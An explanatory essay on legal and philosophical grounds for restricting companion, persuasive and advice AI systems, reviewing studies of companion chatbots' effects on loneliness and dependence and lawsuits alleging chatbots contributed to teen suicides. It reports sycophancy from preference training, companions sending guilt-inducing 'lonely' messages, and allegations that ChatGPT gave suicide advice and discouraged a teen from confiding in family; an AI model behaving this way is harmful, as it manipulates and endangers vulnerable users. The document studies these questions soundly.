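# Grounds for restricting persuasive, companion and advice AI systems

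## What are these systems, and what would justify limiting them?

Persuasive, companion and advice systems are AI programs that affect what people believe, whom they spend time with and what they decide to do. Most are chatbots, which reply in ordinary language to what a user types or says. Legislators in several American states have proposed or passed laws to limit some of them, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about which reasons could justify such laws.

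A persuasive system is instructed or trained to change what people believe or do. Suppose a city council sets up a chatbot to win support for a new bus lane. A shopkeeper writes that the lane will cost him customers, and the chatbot replies with sales figures from streets that already have bus lanes and asks how many of his customers come by car. A companion system offers a continuing social relationship, such as friendship or romance. A widow tells hers that the house is quiet on Sundays, and it brings up the walks she has described, asks whether she went out today and promises to be there tomorrow. People consult an advice system about what to do. A man asks whether the chest pain he gets when climbing stairs can wait until Monday, and the system tells him to ring a doctor today.

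One program can serve all of these uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and the popular chatbots are of this kind. Suppose the man with the chest pain stays in the conversation. He says he is frightened and has nobody to call, and the chatbot keeps him company for an hour. Its provider (the company that runs the system and decides how it behaves) has told it to promote healthy habits, so it then tries to persuade him to stop smoking.

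Laws on companion AI are hard to draft because general-purpose chatbots can also comfort people. A statute limited to products sold as companions would miss that use, while a statute covering every chatbot capable of comfort would also apply to one that a clerk uses for spreadsheets. Legal scholars have not agreed on how to classify these systems either. *Regulating AI Companions*, The Regulatory Review's 2026 survey of their work, lists consumer products, online platforms, medical tools and relationship-like technologies among the candidates.

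### How providers earn money

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to consumers, services to businesses and metered access to developers, and in 2026 it added advertising. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising income reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch and helps pay for free access to ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users. The ads usually follow the chatbot's answer, and most advertisers pay per click or by results, according to the Chinese business news report *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (Caixin, 2026).

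A provider's interests depend on how it earns money. With a flat subscription, it gains when the user renews, while each extra hour of conversation adds to its computing costs. With pay-per-click advertising, it gains when the user reads an answer and then clicks an ad. OpenAI's announcement describes ChatGPT under the heading "Where decisions take shape", which fairly describes an advice system and also suggests why it would appeal to advertisers. An ad below an answer need not change the answer, but it gives the provider a financial interest in what the user decides.

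Time spent matters most for companion systems. Alicia Demanuele and Maggie Arai of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre in Toronto, argue that long use also produces personal data, which providers can sell or use for training. In *AI companions*, they cite early reports that conversations on the companion service Character.ai last four times as long as those on ChatGPT, and that its active users average two hours a day on it. These figures do not distinguish users who cannot stop from those who are enjoying a long story.

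Providers also train their systems on people's opinions of the replies. Commonly, raters compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and training makes replies like it more likely. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. The result is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Demanuele and Arai hold that human feedback tends to reward agreement over accuracy. This can happen without anyone at the provider intending it. A provider can also train against sycophancy, and has some reason to, since a user who makes a bad investment because of flattery may cancel.

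### The restrictions on offer

Restriction here means any legal limit on a system, from a required notice to a ban. The table lists restrictions from mildest to most severe. It describes state bills as they stood in spring 2025, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, compared them in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*.

| Restriction | What the provider must do | Example |
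|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users a fact about the system | North Carolina's SB 624: a notice that chatbots cannot feel emotions such as love |
| Design rule | Leave out a feature, or build one in | New York's A6767: reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals |
| Duty to act on danger signs | Follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide or self-harm | California's SB 243 |
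| Age limit | Keep out users below a certain age | Minnesota's SF 1857: no recreational chatbots for minors |
| Licensing | Obtain approval, or employ approved people | A proposal that the US drug regulator approve therapy chatbots as medical devices |
| Ban | Stop offering the system or function to anyone | A prohibition on romantic chatbots (hypothetical) |

Severity here means how much a willing adult loses, from no options under a notice to the whole system under a ban. The order is rough, because a design rule against remembering past conversations could ruin a companion system that a licence would leave intact. ITIF accepts disclosure, limits on reward features and professional involvement in mental health chatbots. It opposes bans for minors. It also opposes loosely worded duties, such as the "duty of loyalty" to users in the North Carolina bill, arguing that providers who fear lawsuits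 will overcorrect and make the systems harder for everyone to use.

### The kinds of ground

A ground is a reason offered for a restriction. The most widely accepted ground is preventing harm to others. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, held that preventing such harm is always a good reason for a criminal law, if the law would work and no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. Preventing harm to oneself is a more contested ground, because the person harmed has usually agreed to the risk.

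Other grounds for limiting these systems do not require that anyone be injured. Many people would call it wrong for a provider to deceive a user, even if the user ends up better off. Feinberg called evils that damage nobody's interests "freefloating evils", and legal moralism is the view that such evils can justify a law. Another ground is damage to shared institutions. The British judge Patrick Devlin argued that common moral convictions hold a society together, so the law may protect them as it protects the government from subversion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a society needs some shared morality but can survive a change from one to another. Demanuele and Arai make a related argument without Devlin's moralism. They argue that people who rely on undemanding artificial friends may lose practice in negotiation and disagreement, and that public life depends on both. Finally,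 a legislator may hold a view of the good life in which friendship with a machine is a poor way to spend one's years, however pleasant it is.

None of these grounds is enough by itself to justify a restriction. Devlin himself weighed liberty and privacy against the wrongs he wanted to prevent. Prohibition can also push people towards worse suppliers. For example, a user who loses a supervised companion system might turn to an unsupervised one on a home computer.

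### The harm principle

The classic case against most of these grounds is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle holds that society may use power against a competent adult's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him or entreat him, but not compel him. Mill excluded children from the principle and protected dealings between adults only where their consent was "free, voluntary, and undeceived".

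In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments behind the principle. The first is that people know their own interests best, so compelling them for their own good usually fails to help them. This argument depends on the facts and could be wrong in a particular case. The second is that choosing one's own life is part of being a person, whatever the results. Hart criticized the first argument, writing that Mill's typical individual has "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man" whose desires are settled and hard for outsiders to stimulate. If Hart was right, his criticism has more force against a market in which providers can adjust a system to each user's responses.

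Mill was less hostile to regulating sellers than his slogan suggests. He thought the state could require a warning label on poison, since every buyer would want to know what is in the bottle. This reasoning supports telling users once that a companion is a machine, but it works less well for repeated reminders, which a user who has knowingly chosen a fiction may not want. Mill held that people must be free to advise others to do whatever those others are free to do, but he was unsure whether this applied when the adviser profits from the advice. He wrote that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excess was "a real evil", which justified the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees. He still opposed cutting the number of pubs merely to reduce temptation, because he thought that would treat working people as children.

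### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people's liberty for their own good. Dworkin calls it impure when the law restricts one group in order to protect another. Almost every restriction on AI systems has this form, since it limits what providers can do in order to protect users. Dworkin thought it misleading to describe such a law as preventing harm to others when the victim could avoid the harm by declining to take part. A smoker can do this, but people living near a polluting factory cannot.

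Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's choice is not informed, voluntary or competent. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, which ignorance, compulsion, excitement, drink or immaturity can reduce. In his example, a patient, Roe, asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is safe, the state may refuse him, because he has not chosen the harm. If he says he wants the harm for its own sake, the request is so odd that the state may presume he is disturbed and stop him until he shows otherwise. Feinberg found the case most troublesome when Roe understands the risk and accepts it for great pleasure. He thought the state could hardly declare Roe's philosophy unsound, unless the risk was so extreme that it cast doubt on his state of mind. A companion AI user resembles Roe in this last case if she knows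 the companion is a program, has read the warnings and says her evenings with it are worth the harm to her.

Hard paternalism would permit the state to stop her anyway, but Feinberg rejected it. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks Feinberg's case against it is the best available but still fails. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he points out that a seat-belt law and a theocracy that prescribes every detail of life both override a person's judgement, but to enormously different degrees. He argues that an absolute ban on paternalism is fanaticism when the interference is slight and the good at stake is great. This argument is persuasive against an absolute ban, but it doesn't entitle a legislator to assume that the good at stake is great.

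### What a study can show

Several of these grounds depend on facts about causes, and surveys are weak evidence of causes. If a survey finds that people who talk to companion systems for hours are lonelier than others, long use may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to long use, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than luck would explain comes from the condition. The trial measures the average effect on the people who took part, over the weeks it ran. Researchers often state effects in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise in support from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, although it is a 10% increase. For scores on a scale, they often use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely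 scores spread around the average. In a bell-shaped spread, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the exact middle to above about 58% of the comparison group.

### One law under several grounds: a limit on session length

Imagine a law under which every provider must close a conversation after one hour and keep it closed for the next hour.

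A legislator who defends a limit on long conversations as preventing harm to others must show that these conversations lead some users to injure or neglect other people, as when a father leaves small children unattended. Such users may be few. Mill would not punish ordinary drunkenness, but he would place a special restriction on someone convicted of violence while drunk. By the same reasoning, the limit should apply to people with a record of harm. The legislator could broaden the argument by citing the public cost of treating heavy users. A Rhode Island court upheld a motorcycle-helmet law on similar grounds, though Dworkin found the argument very dubious. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) warned that if no line separates conduct that mainly concerns oneself from conduct that concerns others, every paternalistic law can be passed off as protecting someone else.

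The soft paternalist needs facts about why people keep talking past the hour. Perhaps they lose track of time, believe that the system will suffer if they leave, or want to stop and cannot. Later regret would not be enough, because on Feinberg's view, as Arneson reads it, a choice can be voluntary at the time and regretted ten years later. Facts about why people stay would justify limiting only the users whose choice is defective, and nobody can identify those users in advance. Feinberg's answer was to intervene temporarily to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Here that means a pause that shows the user how long she has been talking, with a button to continue.

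Hard paternalism removes the button that lets users continue past the limit. Defending it requires showing that the extra time leaves even informed and willing users worse off, by enough to outweigh their loss of choice. A trial could provide part of this evidence, but many users could benefit from the extra time even if the average user is worse off, and the limit would apply to them too.

Dworkin described another defence that appeals to users' interests without being paternalistic. Workers may all want a forty-hour week, but none can keep to it while others work longer, so the law enforces a judgement they already share. A session limit can be defended this way if users want shorter conversations but cannot have them unless others stop too. That may be true of friends who all talk to the same chatbot at night, and providers may face a similar problem if they fear losing customers to a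 rival without a limit. The defence looks weak for an adult using a companion system alone, since she can set a timer without anyone's agreement.

If the complaint is that providers wrong their users, what matters is what providers do. Demanuele and Arai report that many companion systems send users messages claiming to be sad or bored when "left alone". If that is manipulation (roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement), it wrongs every user who receives such a message, including one who logs off after ten minutes and feels fine. The natural remedy is a rule against the messages, since a one-hour limit on use would still allow them during that hour.

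A limit based on damage to shared institutions would need evidence about whole populations, for example that fewer people attend clubs or council meetings in towns where use is heavy. Trials that assign individuals to use a system or go without it are poorly suited to this, since the supposed damage appears only when many people change at once. The limit would cover everyone, including users whom the system helps, because each user contributes a little to the damage.

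Someone could defend the law by appealing to a view of the good life, claiming that hours with an artificial friend are worth less than they seem to the person who spends them. This claim needs an argument about value, and its defender could accept every measurement of users' mood and health. It would justify limiting companionship for contented and unhappy users alike, but it would not justify ending a conversation about a tax return after an hour.

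## Do companion systems leave their users worse off?

A legislator who wants to limit companion systems for their users' own good needs to know how ordinary use affects them. That depends on what users would otherwise have done with the time. An hour with a chatbot may be worse for someone than an hour with friends but better than an hour alone. Researchers have compared companion use with word games, normal student life, a human stranger and a colder version of the same chatbot. Most measured loneliness, with questions such as how often a person feels left out. Several also measured mood, time spent with other people and emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a system for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce.

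### Companion or no companion

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games such as Wordle. They asked both groups to do this for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and 155 people finished. The games make a good comparison because they involve the same typing and daily routine, without anyone to talk to. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured with a 20-question scale, or in social health, which includes having friends to call on in a crisis. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The app may have encouraged people to seek out others, or it may have left them wanting company it could not supply.

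The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so a simple comparison of final scores would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. The result is therefore evidence against large harms and large benefits, but it does not rule out modest ones.

The results of shorter experiments are more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. People who felt heard by the companion gained most of the relief. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief again, but the relief did not accumulate. That fits the Replika trial, since a companion that helps for an hour each evening could still leave a person's general loneliness unchanged after three weeks.

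The evidence on how companions compare with humans over a longer period is less clear. Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher who led those experiments, reviews the field in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). He describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot every day. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the humans, although meeting in person is also something a human friend can offer.

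The clearest gains over several weeks come from an app designed, unusually, to support mental health. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied 486 undergraduates at three American colleges for six weeks. They gave some of the students Flourish, whose chatbot asks about their mood and suggests exercises such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. The other students had only the usual college support. By the sixth week, positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher among the app users. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging. The researchers found no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. They suggest that students who were mostly well at the start had little room to improve on the clinical measures.

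The students knew whether they had the app, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The company behind Flourish employs two of the researchers, and another co-author, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. Unlike most companion systems, the app directs its users towards other people, and students spent only about five to twenty minutes a week on it. The trial is therefore poor evidence about apps whose providers gain from long conversations, but it does show that a chatbot can offer daily support without making the average student lonelier.

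### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

A companion can be hard to give up even if it hasn't made its user lonelier. To test for this, Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again four weeks after the trial, and 65 people from each group replied. In the Replika group, 22% had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. Most people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to can evidently drop it. The comparison is less informative about the minority who cannot, because a daily crossword may be a stronger habit than a chatbot yet much easier to break.

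Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an activity (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to continue). The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may want to play more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether warm chatbots produce a mild form of this pattern. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations. These numbers make the model friendlier, more interested in the user and readier to claim feelings and experiences of its own. By scaling the numbers up or down, or subtracting them, the researchers made five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes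 every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. Over the same month, the relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. Their users were about six points sadder when conversations ended, a difference that widened over time, and about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the strongest level put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is already fairly close to that peak.

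The averages hide differences between people. Nearly half of the participants came to like and want their chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", but that term is too strong here, because the researchers defined the pattern by ratings of enjoyment and of sadness at parting, which do not show that anyone lost sleep, friends or self-control. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot and some sadness was normal.

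Attachment without any benefit would still be a concern, and Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit. Relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the people who discussed feelings were no worse off and the people who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers therefore suspect that discussing feelings failed to help people rather than harmed them, although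 they had not assigned people at random to the single-conversation group.

A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI provides mixed evidence on whether warmer chatbots make users more dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, users of the expressive voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. But the expressive voice also led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time may hide some of its effect. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a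 free choice, but also less dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, but they compared them with political topics rather than a free choice.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who talked longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This doesn't show that time limits would help, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone having a lonely month may talk more because of it. The links were also weak. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend two hours a day with a companion.

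### People who choose a companion

To study long and intensive use, researchers have to follow people who chose it themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked users how large a part the chatbots played in their lives, how much they used them for company and how much they confided in them. Six questions covered well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

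Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, but the association they found is small. After controlling for initial well-being and later use, they found no significant direct link between heavier use at the start and well-being a year later. They did find an indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, early use one standard deviation above average predicts well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. In a further analysis, more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being, as one would expect if chatbots displace friends.

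The same pattern would also appear if unhappy people withdraw from their friends and turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. A person who became depressed in March, stopped seeing friends and began talking to a chatbot in April would fit their results in May. The researchers also simulated what use might have been at earlier points in the year, and the link with well-being weakened as those points moved back towards the first survey. This could be because unhappiness drives people to chatbots, or because chatbots have an effect that wears off quickly.

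The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using the website through which the researchers recruited them. The people who returned had been less intensive users and less happy at the start than those who did not. Average satisfaction with life was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of this drop may reflect who came back rather than the effect of a year of companionship. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their first answers and adjusts the results, but it cannot account for causes that nobody recorded. The study would understate harm if users whose lives had become much worse ignored the second invitation, and overstate it if users who had found a partner did so.

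More frequent surveys help to show which change comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn think that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse. They urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, and caution is also warranted because the harm found on the single question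 was not significant on the better measure.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of surveys. They collected a year of posts from before and after 1,984 people first posted in forums about Replika. They compared these people with users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants and people who had posted about neither, matching them by their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. Software classified the posts by their language, and the researchers compared how each group changed over time. Relative to all three groups, the Replika users' language of loneliness rose by 63% to 106% on one estimate, and language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 28% to 52%. These percentages are large because such language was rare to begin with. In the analysis that compares changes over time, lonely language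 increased by about half a percentage point.

Matching makes people alike in what researchers can observe before the starting date, but not in what happens to them around that date. One of the 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend and then gave a chatbot a personality like hers. If he had been posting on Reddit, his messages would probably have become sadder that year with or without the chatbot. A forum for companion users may also prompt people to write about loneliness without changing how they feel. Several interviewees valued being able to talk without being judged, but the interviews also included accounts of over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

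### Why the results differ

Trials and surveys cover different people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and they talked to one because it was part of a paid study. Someone who has spent a year shaping a companion on Character.ai has chosen to spend their time that way. An assigned chatbot may therefore be too poor a substitute to show how a chosen one affects its user. There is some evidence that the two are comparable. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had companions to talk to a plain chatbot once a week, and by the third week the participants saw it much as they saw their own. But these people were used to treating chatbots as company, and newcomers may respond differently.

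Surveys of users are also hard to interpret because lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions. Stanford HAI, in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions have lower well-being. The underlying study compared different users at one time, so it cannot separate the effect of the companion from the effect of having few friends.

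The result also depends on what the system is compared with. Flourish did somewhat better than ordinary student life, Replika did no better or worse than word games, and in Li and colleagues' experiment a chatbot did worse than a human peer. These results are compatible, but how much each matters to a legislator depends on what users would do under a restriction. A widow who loses her companion system may phone her sister more often, or she may watch television. None of these researchers took a companion away from people who already relied on one and measured what they did next, which would be the experiment closest to a ban.

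Ten minutes a day for three weeks can hardly weaken a friendship, so short trials would miss a slow displacement of friends by companions even if it were common. Long surveys could detect it, but people drop out and their lives change for other reasons. Companions would also look better in a study that measured only whether users feel cared for than in one that measured only loneliness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users by how close they were to their AI companion. The closer groups reported that their need for care and belonging was much better satisfied, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness.

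### Which restrictions this evidence could support

None of these findings justifies banning companion systems for adults or limiting every adult's time with them. The trials found average effects on general well-being close to zero or slightly positive, and a ban would take away the brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured. But averages can hide serious harm to a few people, and even the largest of these trials is poorly suited to detecting rare events such as suicides and delusions, which must be studied with other kinds of evidence. The participants were adults, so the results cannot settle what the law should do about children.

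The case for a rule is strongest for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as a chatbot's claims to have feelings or a past. The evidence comes from random assignment, and providers control the behaviour. Such a rule also fits soft paternalism, because a user who picks a warm chatbot in the first week has no good way of knowing that its appeal will probably fade while the sadness of parting grows. Providers that train a system on people's opinions of single replies will likewise overestimate how much users will enjoy its warmth a month later. A legislator could require providers to explain these likely effects to users, or to leave the warmest behaviour off until an adult asks for it.

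A ban on warmth would be harder to defend. After twenty sessions, people still found the warmer versions slightly more engaging, and their emotional health was no worse. An informed adult who prefers such a chatbot is choosing something she likes, and Kirk and colleagues detected a downside in users' attachment but not in their well-being. A ban would also have to cover general-purpose systems. In a survey before the trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most of those had used systems such as ChatGPT.

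Heavy users are the natural target for a time limit, but the evidence about them is the weakest because it only correlates how long people chose to talk with how they felt. A provider could answer much of the question by offering a limit to willing heavy users, having half start immediately and half wait, and comparing the groups after three months. Until someone does this, the evidence supports at most a pause that users can dismiss.

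Restricting isolated people would be even harder to justify. They may be the users whom companions harm most, or those with the fewest other sources of comfort. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 chatbot users with more loneliness, poorer mental health or lower self-esteem. These users reported no larger effect on their social lives than the rest, although a real difference could go undetected in so small a group. A law that turned away lonely adults would also require providers to find out who is lonely. Requiring providers to share usage records with independent researchers, with privacy properly protected, would burden those users much less. Researchers currently work with limited information; Zhang and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether Character.ai had changed its chatbots during the year they were studying.

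## What do deaths and mental health crises show?

Suicide and psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions) are too rare for trials of companion systems to measure, so evidence about them comes from lawsuits, providers' estimates of how many users are in crisis, and hospital records. A complaint in a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. Chat logs record what the user and the system wrote, but each side chooses which parts to quote. No judge or jury has yet found, in any of the cases described here, that a chatbot caused a death.

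### The Setzer and Raine cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a Game of Thrones chatbot on Character.ai. Garcia and other families made claims against Google and the company behind Character.ai, including negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and rejected a free-speech defence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

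The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement does not establish what caused Setzer's death, since a company may pay to avoid a trial whether or not it expects to lose. JURIST adds that he had been struggling with his mental health. Those struggles might explain his death on their own, or they might have made him more vulnerable to the chatbot.

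Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*).

Both sides cite the chat logs, but they count different things. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did and discouraged him from sharing his thoughts with his family. The Center, a campaign group, advised the family's lawyers. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. Both counts may be right, but neither shows much about the replies that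 mattered most, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in a hundred replies and give a dangerous answer in the next.

Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said that the quoted chats needed more context. The misuse defence concerns who should be held responsible. Even if Adam broke OpenAI's rules, the replies may have been unsafe for other distressed users whom the company could have expected to break them too. The case has no reported verdict. Other families have brought similar suits, and San Francisco's Superior Court has handled a group of them together since February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation that brings such cases.

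### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people into suicide. Except for those about the defendants' public statements, the state makes all its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand.

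Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has drawn attention to Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT affirmed Enneking's lack of self-worth and that OpenAI never told the authorities about his specific and imminent plans (The Capitolist, *Florida sues OpenAI*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida requested a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply before any trial, to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

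Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints are therefore not eight independent investigations. The states seek penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT operates (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The suits are at an early stage.

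The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They could prove that the company misled consumers without proving that ChatGPT raised the number of suicides. A victory on that charge would support rules on what providers may claim but would be weak evidence about what causes deaths.

### How many users are in crisis?

The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, including some of the same people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high energy that can bring grandiose ideas. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, as the Australian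 Psychological Society reported. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed.

When a condition is rare, a small error in detecting it can greatly distort the count. Suppose OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000. Among 800 million users, that would be 400,000 people, most of the 560,000 counted as showing apparent signs of psychosis or mania. The system would also miss people whose messages did not reveal their condition. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

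Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show what caused the crises. A person may have been suicidal for months before mentioning it to a chatbot, and may feel better or worse after the conversation.

### How many deaths would occur if ChatGPT had no effect?

Assume that ChatGPT neither causes nor prevents any suicides, and that its users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the worldwide average. The expected number of deaths among 800 million users is then:

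800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 a year

About 1,540 users would die by suicide every week, or 80,000 a year, even if the chatbot caused none of the deaths. The true figure depends on the users' ages and countries. A rate of 5 per 100,000 would give 40,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 15 would give 120,000. If one in twenty of the 80,000 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, their families could find 4,000 distressing chat logs a year. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, not all of them about suicide. A company with this many users could easily face that many suits even if its chatbot were harmless.

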